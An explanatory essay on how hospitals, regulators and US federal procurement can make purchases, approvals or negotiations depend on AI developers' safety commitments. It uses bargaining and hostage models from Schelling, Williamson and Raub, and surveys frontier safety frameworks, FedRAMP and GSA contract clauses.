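# Requiring safety commitments before deploying, approving or negotiating with AI developers

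## What does it mean to require safety commitments first?

AI developers are the companies that train and supply advanced AI models. Outside parties that have something a developer wants, such as customers, regulators and insurers, can refuse to buy, approve or talk until the developer makes a safety commitment, which is a stated promise to test, limit, secure, disclose or hold back a model. Such a requirement is a precondition. Some preconditions call for an act, such as finishing a test, rather than a promise.

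A hospital might want a model to help its doctors read scans, but refuse to install it until the developer promises that independent testers will check it and that the hospital will hear promptly when something goes wrong. Such demands are fairly ordinary. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American hospitals, insurers and medical suppliers, published the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which includes a vendor review that ends in approval, conditional approval or rejection. Its sample contract requires vendors to report critical incidents within 2 hours and others within 24, hire an outside firm to attack their systems once a year, and put every update through the hospital's test environment before it goes live.

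The hospital has a particular reason to want the warnings. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm but usually can't see that an AI tool had any part in their care. The hospital also can't count on hearing about problems from other hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, encourages reports of AI safety events but does not require them, according to the National Law Review.

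### What an outside party can withhold

The hospital is withholding a purchase. Any customer can do this, including a government department, though it has to work through procurement, the rules and process for buying goods and services.

Regulators, unlike customers, control legal approval. If the scan-reading model counts as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration may have to clear it, and the developer can't avoid that by finding a less demanding hospital. Unlike a customer's condition, which binds only the parties who agreed to it, a legal requirement for a permit applies whatever the parties agree.

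The third thing that can depend on safety commitments is a seat in negotiations over how to oversee AI. Whoever convenes the talks, usually a government, decides who gets one. Officials can decline to discuss inspections, reporting rules or a wider agreement until a company has made some safety commitment. This question matters now because the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the Accord, on 29 September 2026.

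These refusals don't all harm a developer equally. If one hospital refuses, the developer loses one sale, while a missing clearance can shut it out of a whole market. Losing a seat in talks mainly hurts a company that wants a say in the rules, and may not hurt one that was happy to have none.

A threat or promise is credible if its maker will have reason to carry it out when the time comes. The hospital's threat to walk away is credible if it can use another product or manage without one. If the radiologists have already told the board that they can't cope without the model, the developer can probably wait for the hospital to give in. The same condition applies to the developer's promise to report incidents. Reporting one may lead the customer to switch the model off, so even a developer that made the promise sincerely may have reason to break it when an incident happens.

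A commitment is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and then penalise or stop it. For the hospital, detecting a breach is probably harder than acting on it, because a developer that doesn't report a fault also hides that there was one to report. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends audit rights partly for this reason. Under its sample clause, the customer can inspect the vendor's systems and security controls on 30 days' notice, and the vendor then has 30 days to fix what the auditors find. Some promises are credible without being enforceable. A developer might report every fault because hospitals talk to one another and it wants to sell to other hospitals.

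### Condition, duty and pledge

The hospital's two demands look alike, but a lawyer would probably draft them differently.

Parties can make independent testing a condition of their contract taking effect. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, calls this a "suspensive condition", though lawyers in many countries say "condition precedent". It makes the contract, or one obligation in it, depend on an uncertain future event. In one illustration, which is close to the hospital's case, two companies agree that a software licence will depend on an independent engineer's approval. If the engineer honestly refuses, the licence never takes effect. If the supplier bribes the engineer, it can't rely on the decision, whether the bribe was for an approval or, because the supplier regretted the bargain, for a refusal.

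However, a failed condition is different from a broken promise. LexPlug's *Merritt Hill Vineyards, Inc. v. Windy Heights Vineyard, Inc* summarizes a 1983 New York case over the sale of a grape-growing business. Under the rule in that case, a party whose condition fails can walk away and may get its deposit back, but it can't claim damages unless the other side also promised that the condition would be met. A testing condition therefore lets the hospital refuse an unapproved model, but the hospital can't claim damages for six wasted months unless the developer also promised the tests.

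The developer has a continuing duty under the contract to notify the hospital of incidents, which begins when the contract takes effect and lasts as long as the model is in use. If the developer breaches this duty at any point, the hospital can seek damages or, under the Council's sample terms, end the contract on 30 days' notice if the developer doesn't fix the breach. UNIDROIT warns that lists of "conditions precedent" in large commercial deals often mix real conditions with one party's promises, so the label doesn't reliably show which kind a term is.

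A public pledge has no counterparty. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, had agreed to a list of voluntary commitments. The AGORA database reproduces the list as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below those thresholds. They also reserved the right to change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 were also voluntary.

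Nobody gave anything in return for the Seoul promises, so no customer has a contract to sue on. The promises are also weak because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The text has companies take input from governments "as appropriate", but they don't need a government's consent. Contracts can have a similar weakness. Under the UNIDROIT rules, a party that keeps complete discretion over whether to go ahead may have no obligation, not even a conditional one. That rule doesn't apply to the Seoul companies because they weren't offering a contract.

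A pledge can still be useful to outside parties, because a customer can copy it into a contract and a legislature can make it law.

### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

The Seoul companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks to show how they were keeping their promises. Each framework is the developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

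Much of their content takes the form of if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an early full account of the idea. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it delays release or further development if it needs more time to build them. The rule is attractive partly because people can agree on it even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them never to arrive should think that the promise requires little more than testing.

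For example, a developer might commit to restricting a model if it breaks into a mock hospital network without human help in at least one of twenty attempts. The developer would offer the model only to security teams it has vetted, and would store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where thieves are very unlikely to reach them. It would release the model more widely only after hired attackers had tried and failed to get the same behaviour out of the ordinary product.

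The developer needs to protect the model's weights from theft as well as restrict access to the model. Restricting access does little good if someone steals the weights, because a thief can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

The threshold is hard to get right. A model that succeeds one time in twenty on average has about a 36 per cent chance of failing twenty independent attempts in a row (0.95 to the power of 20). An outside party that negotiates over the threshold but ignores the number of attempts therefore leaves much of the result to luck. A model that fails under lazy prompting may succeed when a skilled tester gives it better instructions and tools. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised a similar exercise from its training data. The Carnegie Endowment account recommends a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest a model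 is getting close to the dangerous capability rather than when it clearly has it.

The "then" part of an if-then commitment varies a lot between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's policy was to withhold a "high" risk model from release and to stop developing a "critical" one. At NVIDIA, the top risk score called for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve published frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for revising the framework.

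Outside parties often accept a developer's own safety framework as the commitment they are asking for. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which turns a pledge into a legal duty. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers. A decent reason for relying on these frameworks is that hospitals and most legislators don't know how to test a model for help with bioweapons, so they borrow from people who have tried. The Carnegie Endowment account presents voluntary commitments partly as prototypes for regulation.

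The drawback is that the developer writes the framework itself. The California law's passage on thresholds requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. Meta and NVIDIA would both answer yes to an outside party that asked only whether they had a framework. The outside party would learn more by asking what the company must do at the highest level of risk, and who decides that a model has reached it.

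### Why the order matters

Before the hospital signs, the developer wants the sale and the hospital can still say no. Afterwards, the hospital connects the model to its patient records, trains its staff and rearranges its work around the new tool, and each step makes leaving more expensive. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists lock-in among the dangers of a weak contract. It recommends that vendors give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before they retire a product, which roughly indicates how long a hospital may need to switch to another system. If the hospital first asks for incident reports in year two, it has less leverage because it can't easily replace the supplier.

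The developer also depends on the hospital. A hospital that pays by subscription can stop paying, so a developer that hopes for a renewal has some reason to keep its commitments. The hospital can also write later decision points into the contract. Under the Council's sample terms, it may delay or reject an update that fails its validation tests, so each update gives it another chance to refuse while the developer still wants something from it.

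Some customers get no chance to set conditions before AI is deployed. The Council reports that medical devices have received AI features through routine software updates, and that suppliers of patient-record systems have switched on AI tools, without anyone at the hospital starting a review. Because the hospital was already a customer when the AI was added, its first opportunity to set a precondition may be the next contract renewal.

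Something similar is probably true of the other things an outside party can withhold. A regulator finds it easier to refuse a new product than to take an approved one away from patients who use it. A government that has publicly opened talks may be slow to leave them.

### Two objections

One objection to this approach is that outside parties lack the power to insist on commitments. A single hospital is a small customer, and the developer can sell to other hospitals instead. The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes vendors that impose one-sided terms, and some that won't sign a hospital's business associate agreement, the standard contract under US health privacy law for suppliers that handle patient records. A vendor that won't sign that contract is unlikely to accept an outside test of its model. Hospitals also often buy from a software company that has built its product on someone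 else's model, so any safety commitment about the model would have to come from a firm with which the hospital has no contract.

The other objection is that developers will make commitments and then not keep them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They add that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because the frameworks are recent and there is no standard external audit.

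The objections are connected, which makes the record harder to interpret. An outside party with little power tends to get the promises that burden a developer least. So when a developer signs, the demand may have worked, or the developer may only have been giving up very little.

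## When will a developer accept a precondition, and keep it?

A developer facing a precondition first decides whether the deal is worth having on those terms. Once it has the deal, often months later, it decides whether to do what it promised. If the developer refuses the precondition, the outside party must decide whether to carry out its threat to walk away.

Most of the theory about such decisions comes from economists who were thinking about house sales, strikes and supply contracts.

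### Gaining power by giving up choices

Many negotiations have a range of terms that both sides would prefer to no deal. Each side would concede within that range if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so neither can easily convince the other that its position is final. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a party can get its way by visibly giving up its ability to concede.

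His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer can say that he won't go higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't go higher is now true, and a seller who can see the bet does best to accept $16,000. The seller can avoid this only by paying the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the buyer can make that harder by betting with many people.

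Few people make bets like this, but Schelling lists ordinary arrangements that work the same way. A company's board may authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then not meet again for months. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature has no time to change. A union may announce its demand so publicly that backing down would ruin its position in the next negotiation, though this works only if other people can see both the demand and the final terms. All of these arrangements carry the risk that both sides will commit to incompatible positions and get no deal, even though both wanted one.

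The essay became the second chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) describes a scholar who had always treated conflict and common interest as separable until learning from the book that they could be parts of one structure. A hospital and an AI developer have both, since they both want the sale but disagree about who should bear the cost of making the model safer.

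Promises raise a different problem from threats. A party needs to make a promise when the other side must act first and then trust it to keep its word. Schelling points out that textbooks list "the right to be sued" among the privileges of a corporation. This right helps a company borrow money, because a lender will deal with a company it can take to court. For the same reason, a developer that wants to be believed can benefit from facing a penalty for its own bad behaviour.

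### When the developer signs and when it keeps its word

In a simple model, the developer gains G from the deal, and keeping its safety promise costs it c. If it breaks the promise, the customer finds out with probability q, and the developer then loses L, which might be a fine, a refund or a cancelled contract. A developer that refuses the deal gets nothing.

A developer that signs gets G − c if it keeps the promise and G − qL on average if it breaks it. So an honest developer, one that does whatever it signs, will sign if G is greater than c. A developer that cares only about profit will keep the promise if qL is greater than c. A developer that plans to cheat from the start will sign if G is greater than qL.

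Let G be 50, c be 10 and L be 20.

| The developer's choice | Customer finds 30% of breaches | Customer finds 60% of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the deal | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and keep the promise | 40 | 40 |
| Sign and break the promise | 44 | 38 |

The developer saves 10 by cheating. At q = 0.3 the expected penalty is 6, so it signs and then breaks the promise. At q = 0.6 the expected penalty is 12, so it keeps the promise. Its choice changes at q = 0.5, where the expected penalty equals the saving.

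An outside party can easily have the leverage to get a promise from a developer without the leverage to make the developer keep it. For example, a government department with a very large contract to award can get almost any promise it asks for, but the size of the contract gives the developer no reason to keep its word unless a breach puts some of that money at risk.

The signature is also weak evidence of the developer's intentions. Even at q = 0.6, a developer that plans to cheat will sign, because it expects a net gain of 38. To deter it from signing, the penalty would have to be more than 83, so that the expected loss exceeded 50.

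Asking for more can make this worse. Suppose the customer demands a much stronger safeguard, which costs the developer 60, and the customer still finds only 30 per cent of breaches. An honest developer now refuses because it would lose 10 on the deal, while a dishonest one signs and expects to make 44, as before. A customer that demands a lot but checks poorly therefore tends to end up with suppliers that don't intend to comply.

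In AI, q is probably the weakest number. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that consumers can't judge the safety of aviation software for themselves and will have similar trouble with complex machine-learning models. They add that developers and regulators may also find it very hard to measure how safe a model is. Waiting to see what goes wrong after release produces information, but only after somebody has been harmed.

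The customer can raise q by writing the precondition in terms of things it can observe. Schelling advises bargainers to do this even when those things aren't what they care about. For example, a firm pays its sales staff a commission because it can count sales but can't measure effort. Similarly, a customer that can't tell whether a developer has been "careful" with a dangerous capability can require an outside tester's report by the first of March and see whether it arrives. But the developer may then do what the customer can observe and neglect the rest.

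Splitting the deal into stages helps too. Suppose the customer pays half of the 50 at the start and the other half only if a first inspection finds no breach. The developer now stands to lose 45 rather than 20. Even at q = 0.3, the expected loss is 13.5, enough to make it keep the promise. In Schelling's example, two people will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to give the whole sum first, but if they alternate small gifts, neither ever has more than one small gift at risk.

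### Putting something at risk

L may also be something the developer hands over or puts at risk in advance, which economists call a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasted the credible threats that rivals make with the credible commitments that people make to support trade. He thought the commitments were the more important subject.

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) explains why anyone would volunteer a hostage, using a model of a supplier that must buy special equipment before it knows whether its customer will go through with an order. Suppose the equipment costs 15 and making the goods costs 20 more. The customer doesn't yet know what the goods will be worth to it, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover the equipment cost from the orders that aren't cancelled,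 and the lowest price at which it breaks even is 50. At that price, the customer confirms its order only half the time.

Now the customer offers a deposit of 15, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The supplier can break even at a price of 35. Because cancelling would cost it the deposit, the customer confirms whenever the goods are worth more than 20 to it, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Its average gain, after subtracting lost deposits, rises from 12.5 to 17. The customer offers the deposit voluntarily because doing so gets it a lower price.

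An AI developer can gain by putting down a deposit that it forfeits if it hides an incident. A hospital, for example, has to bear the cost of installing a model before it can know whether the developer will report incidents honestly. If the developer puts down the deposit, the hospital may pay more for the model, or agree to a purchase it would otherwise have turned down.

In the simplest version of the model in Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the other side always notices cheating, and the hostage must be worth more to the person who posts it than the gain from cheating. This is the rule above with q equal to 1. A hostage needn't be a formal contract term. In Raub's example, a new employee buys a house near the office, which makes leaving early expensive, so the employer can spend money on training.

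A bigger hostage isn't always better, because honest parties can lose theirs too. Suppose the customer wrongly concludes one time in ten that an honest developer has broken its promise, perhaps after a fault that nobody could have prevented. With q at 0.6 and L at 20, keeping the promise now costs the developer 12 on average, the original 10 plus 2 in undeserved penalties. That equals the expected penalty for cheating, so the developer no longer has an incentive to keep its promise. The customer can restore the incentive by raising L to 25. But if it raises L to 500, the undeserved penalties alone cost an honest developer 50 on average, and it won't sign. Raub's fuller model also sets an upper limit on the hostage when things can go wrong without anyone cheating.

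Whoever holds the hostage may also be tempted to keep it, and Williamson warns that they can contrive a breach or rely on a technicality to do so. If the hostage is only meant to show good faith, he suggests giving something that matters to the giver but is worth little to the holder. A developer could agree to pay its penalties into a fund for independent safety research, so that the customer makes no money by accusing it. But a customer harmed by a breach may need the money, and Raub finds that when the risk of accidents is high, the hostage must also compensate the person doing the trusting.

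People also misjudge what a hostage is worth. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how John Marshall gave King Stephen of England his second son, William, as security for an agreement, then brought in supplies and troops and prepared for a siege. When the king threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son, and the hammer and anvil to forge more. The king couldn't bring himself to do it. Friedman blames Stephen for overestimating the boy's value to his father. A customer might make the same mistake by counting on bad publicity to frighten a developer that has already had plenty of it and kept its sales. In *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, a study of Japanese car makers and their suppliers, Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006) argue that the strength of such an arrangement depends on how durable and observable the hostage is, as well as on its value.

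Stephen made another mistake. Even if John had loved the boy more, the threat was one that the king didn't want to carry out.

### Would the outside party really walk away?

Customers often have Stephen's problem. Suppose a hospital gets a benefit of 30 from a model if the developer makes a safety promise and keeps it, 15 from the same model with no promise, and 10 from using something else. The hospital announces that it won't buy without the promise, and the developer refuses. The hospital then buys the model anyway, because 15 is better than 10.

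A developer that can work this out will refuse from the start, because it earns 50 by holding out and 40 by signing and complying. The hospital's demand fails even though the developer would have accepted it rather than lose the sale and the promise was worth more to the hospital than it would have cost the developer.

The hospital can make its threat credible the way the house buyer did. Suppose its board adopts a public rule against buying models without the promise, and breaking the rule would lower the managers' payoff by 8, through embarrassment and trouble with auditors. Buying without the promise is now worth 7 instead of 15. Walking away is still worth 10, so the hospital will refuse, and the developer gets 40 if it makes the promise and nothing if it doesn't. If all goes well, the developer makes the promise, and the hospital neither breaks its rule nor walks away.

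Any cost above 5 would have been enough to make the hospital's refusal credible. The refusal would also be credible without a rule if the hospital could find another product worth 16 to it. Looking for a second supplier may therefore strengthen its bargaining position more than sending a firmly worded letter would.

Exceptions weaken the rule quickly. If the managers expect to get a waiver half the time, the expected loss from giving in falls from 8 to 4. Buying without the promise is then worth 11, which is better than walking away, so the threat to walk away is no longer credible. Schelling warns that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less believable, because when the time comes to carry it out, both sides will want to avoid the consequence and will look for a reading of the words that lets them. His example is the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced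 in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The plan was hard to believe because the agency hadn't settled the base amounts from which it would add or subtract, so no one could have told afterwards whether it had done either.

A rule that demands only a signature can lead both sides to prefer a worthless promise to a confrontation. In the case where the hospital finds 30 per cent of breaches, the developer does better by signing and cheating, which gets it an expected 44. If a broken promise leaves the hospital about as well off as no promise at all, the hospital gets 15 by accepting the empty signature, 10 by walking away and 7 by openly breaking its rule. By accepting, the hospital can also truthfully say that it followed its rule. Requiring a completed test makes this harder, since the hospital would have to see the result before it paid.

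An outside party should probably make smaller threats where it can. A hospital whose only penalty is cancelling the whole contract won't use it over one late incident report, and the developer knows this. If each late report costs the developer a small part of its fee, the hospital can carry out the threat the first time, which makes the next one easier to believe. Schelling gives the same advice about foreign aid, where a threat to cut off a country entirely may not be believable because carrying it out would be too painful for the donor.

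All of this applies to bad demands as well as good ones. A customer that wants a developer to remove safeguards can bind itself in the same way.

### Why buyers combine

So far the customer has been large enough to matter. Now suppose that a safeguard costs the developer 10, however many customers benefit from it, and that each hospital's contract is worth 5. If one hospital insists on the safeguard, the developer would spend 10 to earn 5, so it gives up the contract. If two insist, it would break even, so it doesn't care either way. If three insist, it would earn 15, so it builds the safeguard.

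This resembles Schelling's example of two neighbours and a drainage ditch. The ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of them, so neither would dig it alone, but it is worth $1,600 to them together. AI suits this kind of cooperation because developers can often build a safeguard once and use it for every customer. Cooperation works less well for work that a developer must do separately for each customer, such as testing a model against a particular hospital's records, because the cost rises with every hospital that joins.

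A joint demand can fail if one of the three hospitals buys the model without the safeguard, because the other two can offer only 10 between them and the developer no longer gains by building the safeguard. A fourth hospital would protect the group against one deserter, but it would also tempt each member to buy early, leave the negotiating to the other three, and still get the safeguard when they won it. Joining together also doesn't make the hospitals' threat more credible if each of them would give in when refused, so the group needs a rule that penalizes members for buying separately.

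The other difficulty comes from jobs that one member has to do alone. In another of Schelling's examples, a scout troop is worth eight hours of work a week to each of two neighbours, but running it takes ten. They may never agree, because one of them has to do the whole job and there's no custom of paying a neighbour for it. If only one hospital in a group has staff who can test AI models, that hospital may decide not to do the work unless the others pay for it.

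Buyers can also work together after signing, by sharing what their checks find. Suppose three hospitals each have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a breach, and their checks are independent. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If any discovery brings the full penalty of 20, the expected loss rises from 6 to about 13, and a developer that would have cheated a single hospital keeps its promise. If all three hospitals use the same test, their checks won't be fully independent and the gain would be smaller.

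### What the model leaves out

Some critics would reject the whole approach. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's work on bargaining is constrained by microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War, and that he misrepresents what happened over Cuba and Vietnam, two of his main examples. The criticism probably matters less for a software contract than for a missile crisis, since companies do add up costs and revenues. It still applies to executives who take a demand as an insult, and to officials who care more about winning than about the terms. The model is best used to check whether a promise makes sense for the developer that signs it, since it can't predict what a particular company will do.

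Rival suppliers are the most serious omission, because they raise the cost of keeping a promise. Suppose a safety test delays the developer's launch and lets a less careful competitor take 35 worth of its other business. The cost of compliance then rises from 10 to 45. The developer still signs, because 50 is more than 45. But at q = 0.6 it expects 38 from breaking the promise and only 5 from keeping it. Competition can therefore lead developers to sign commitments and then break them.

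Askell and colleagues study this problem as a game between two developers that each either invest in safety or cut corners. A developer might earn 40 if both invest and 5 if it invests while its rival cuts corners. Cutting corners might earn it 50 if the rival invests and 20 if both cut corners. It then does better by cutting corners whatever the rival does, although both developers would do better if both invested than if both cut corners. An expected penalty of 12 reduces the rewards for cutting corners to 38 and 8. If p is the chance that the rival invests, the developer now invests when 40p + 5(1 − p) is greater than 38p + 8(1 − p), or when p is above 60 per cent. So the developer needs both the penalty and some confidence in its rival before it will invest.

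An outside party can provide some of that confidence by making the same demand of every developer. A careful developer then has less reason to fear that a rival will use the delay to overtake it. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, lawsuits and customers have raised the minimum safety standard they must all meet.

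A lax rival also makes the customer's threat to switch more credible. If the rival's product without safeguards is worth 16 to the hospital, the hospital will switch rather than give in, so the first developer has good reason to take its demand seriously. But if that developer refuses anyway, the hospital will carry out its threat and gain no safety, because the rival's model has no safeguards either.

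Developers may also value safety for its own sake, which lowers the net cost of keeping a promise. If the people who run a company would pay 6 to have the safeguard anyway, the promise has a net cost of 4, and even the weaker check at q = 0.3 is enough to hold them to it. If they would pay more than 10, they would build it without being asked, and the precondition only records their intention. Askell and colleagues assume as a worst case that companies care only about profit, but say they don't believe this of real companies. They also worry that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way. That worry is reasonable, but a customer signing a five-year contract has to consider that the people who care about safety may leave.

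The model also assumes that everyone knows c, but a customer usually has to guess it. If the true cost is equally likely to be 10 or 18, an expected penalty of 12 is enough to make a low-cost developer keep its promise, but a high-cost one will cheat. At q = 0.6, the customer needs an L above 30 to make both comply, and it may not know that. It also can't easily tell them apart, because with 50 to gain both will sign. A signature carries much information only when the deal is small compared with the penalty. If the deal were worth 15 and L were 30, the high-cost developer would expect to lose 18 whether it complied or cheated, so only the low-cost one would sign. Raub finds, in a different set-up, that a hostage can show that someone is reliable only if posting it costs reliable people less than it costs others.

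The developer may not know c either. It may honestly believe when it signs that a safeguard will cost 10, then find out a year later that it costs 30, so the promise no longer makes sense. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can also fall short unintentionally, because it didn't foresee the consequences of underinvesting in safety. A penalty large enough to cover every surprise would deter honest developers, so a contract that runs for years probably needs a clause for renegotiating the safeguard when its cost changes, although a developer can also use that clause to escape its commitment.

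Repeated business usually makes promises stronger, since a developer caught cheating loses later sales as well as L. If the next contract is certain to come up, would bring a profit of 40, and would be lost if the developer were caught, the total loss from being caught is 60. Even at q = 0.3, the expected loss is 18. The promise holds as long as the developer thinks there is better than a one-in-three chance of another contract. The customer also has a reputation to protect. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has future claimants to think about. A large hospital group or a government department can similarly point to its other suppliers.

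However, reputation deters a developer from breaking a promise only if the customer would hear about the breach, so it doesn't help when nobody can check the promise. The developer must also expect to need the customer later. Askell and colleagues accept that repeated dealings generally make cooperation easier, but add that very rapid progress in AI could make development more like a game that the companies play only once. A developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead of everyone may decide that breaking one promise is worth the damage to its reputation. A customer that suspects this should rely less on future business and more on deposits, staged payments and tests that finish before it pays.

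## Can customers make a purchase depend on safety commitments?

A single hospital can rarely insist on much, but the US government can insist on more because it buys a lot of software and writes its own purchasing rules. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that this lets officials make a voluntary safety measure a condition of doing federal business. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, was responding to a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to let the government test advanced models before release and disclaims any licensing requirement.

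The largest developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. Tillipman writes that contractors in that position lobby, protest and sue, but rarely give up the government as a customer.

### From a preference to a requirement

Congress can write a requirement into a statute, as it did with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Statutes take a long time to pass but are also hard to undo. No statute requires the testing in the June order.

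The president can set terms for federal purchases without Congress. The president states a policy in an executive order, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to apply it, and procurement officials turn it into contract terms. They can amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, or issue a "deviation", which departs from the rulebook for a whole class of contracts and can take effect before the rulebook is amended. An order against "woke AI" was carried out this way. The budget office issued a memo on "unbiased AI principles", and the Department of Energy then told its staff to put an AI clause into contracts and warned that a contractor who broke it could lose the contract. That clause concerns political neutrality, but officials could use the same process for a safety test.

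An agency can also set terms by itself. When it invites bids, it can ask whether each vendor takes part in the government's testing and take the answer into account. The contracting officer, who is in charge of the purchase, may also consider participation when judging whether a company is "responsible", meaning fit to hold a contract. But the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts that much of the government buys through, limits this power. Its rules, set out in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), require an officer who finds a company not responsible to give it written reasons. The officer should also avoid repeating the finding based on the same past performance, because repeated refusals can amount to a ban that nobody has formally imposed.

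Agencies can quickly write terms one at a time, but outsiders struggle to track them across thousands of contracts. A company knows where to fight a bill in Congress, but Tillipman thinks it has much less chance of stopping a requirement that appears piecemeal in scoring rules and contract clauses, and that the public has just as little chance of seeing what the government has asked for.

### Pass or fail, or a better score

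A safety requirement can be a floor that a vendor must meet to be eligible, or what Tillipman calls a discriminator, a factor that improves a vendor's score but isn't compulsory.

Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and awards 10 of those points for an independent safety test. One vendor has taken the test and earns 78 of the other 90 points, for a total of 88. A rival that hasn't taken the test earns 82, so it loses even though it scored higher on the other criteria. An untested vendor can still win under this system if it beats the tested one by more than 10 points on those criteria. If the agency required the test, the rival couldn't have won however good its bid was.

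A minimum safety requirement is stricter than scoring vendors on safety, but it leaves the agency with nobody to buy from if no vendor meets it, so vendors may expect a waiver. Scoring avoids this problem because the agency never has to threaten to cancel the purchase. But it works only if at least one serious competitor earns points for safety, because otherwise no vendor is at a disadvantage.

Tillipman argues that scoring often has more effect at first, because vendors respond to it before anyone has announced a mandate. Once most of them have complied, the agency can make the scoring factor a minimum requirement with little difficulty.

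### How FedRAMP went from guidance to law

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget on how agencies should decide whether a cloud service was secure enough to use. It gave agencies a common security baseline, so they didn't have to repeat the whole analysis for a service that others had already assessed. Few agencies had the staff for that work, and none wanted to be blamed for choosing an insecure supplier. Authorization soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act.

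AI developers faced the requirement when they began selling to agencies. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought FedRAMP accreditation, but the process is often long. In the meantime, they reached federal customers through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms.

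A certification requirement therefore led developers to apply for a security review and to accept an intermediary while they waited. However, FedRAMP assesses whether a cloud service protects the government's information, so a model could pass and still give useful advice on making a pathogen.

Tillipman expects testing of advanced models to become more of a requirement in the same way. Agencies can't easily judge how dangerous a model is, so they will rely on a central assessment. In March 2026 GSA arranged for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to support evaluations on the platform where agencies try out AI. CAISI is the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models by agreement with developers. Once a developer can say its model has been through the government's process, purchasing officials will probably give that some weight, even if the solicitation (the document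 that invites bids) doesn't mention it.

Buyers may misread the credential. Under the June order, the government labels a model when its capabilities are serious enough to need special handling. The label is a warning, and Tillipman stresses that it isn't a seal of approval.

FedRAMP also doesn't show how often guidance becomes law. Tillipman's other example is the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for defence contractors. It grew out of a 2010 executive order, and industry narrowed and delayed it for years. She chose both examples because they eventually became requirements, so federal guidance that agencies ignored wouldn't be among them.

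### When a federal standard reaches everyone else

Section 508 applied only to federal purchases, but it also changed products sold to other buyers. Vendors had to document that their technology was accessible. Other public bodies and private companies began asking for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into the ordinary product than to maintain a separate federal one.

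Some AI safeguards would probably spread for the same reason. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or protects its weights from theft does so for every customer at once. But developers can vary other safeguards, such as the instructions, filters and monitoring around a model, for each customer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered government versions of their products. A federal rule about what a model must refuse to do might therefore never reach the commercial version. An agency that wants its purchase to improve safety beyond its own use should ask for work that the developer does once, on the model itself.

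### The General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA's clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001, went through three versions in 2026. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and banned any component that a foreign company had made or controlled. It gave the government ownership of its data and of anything custom-built for it, and barred suppliers from training models on that data. It also included a broad licence for lawful government uses, which GSA narrowed in June.

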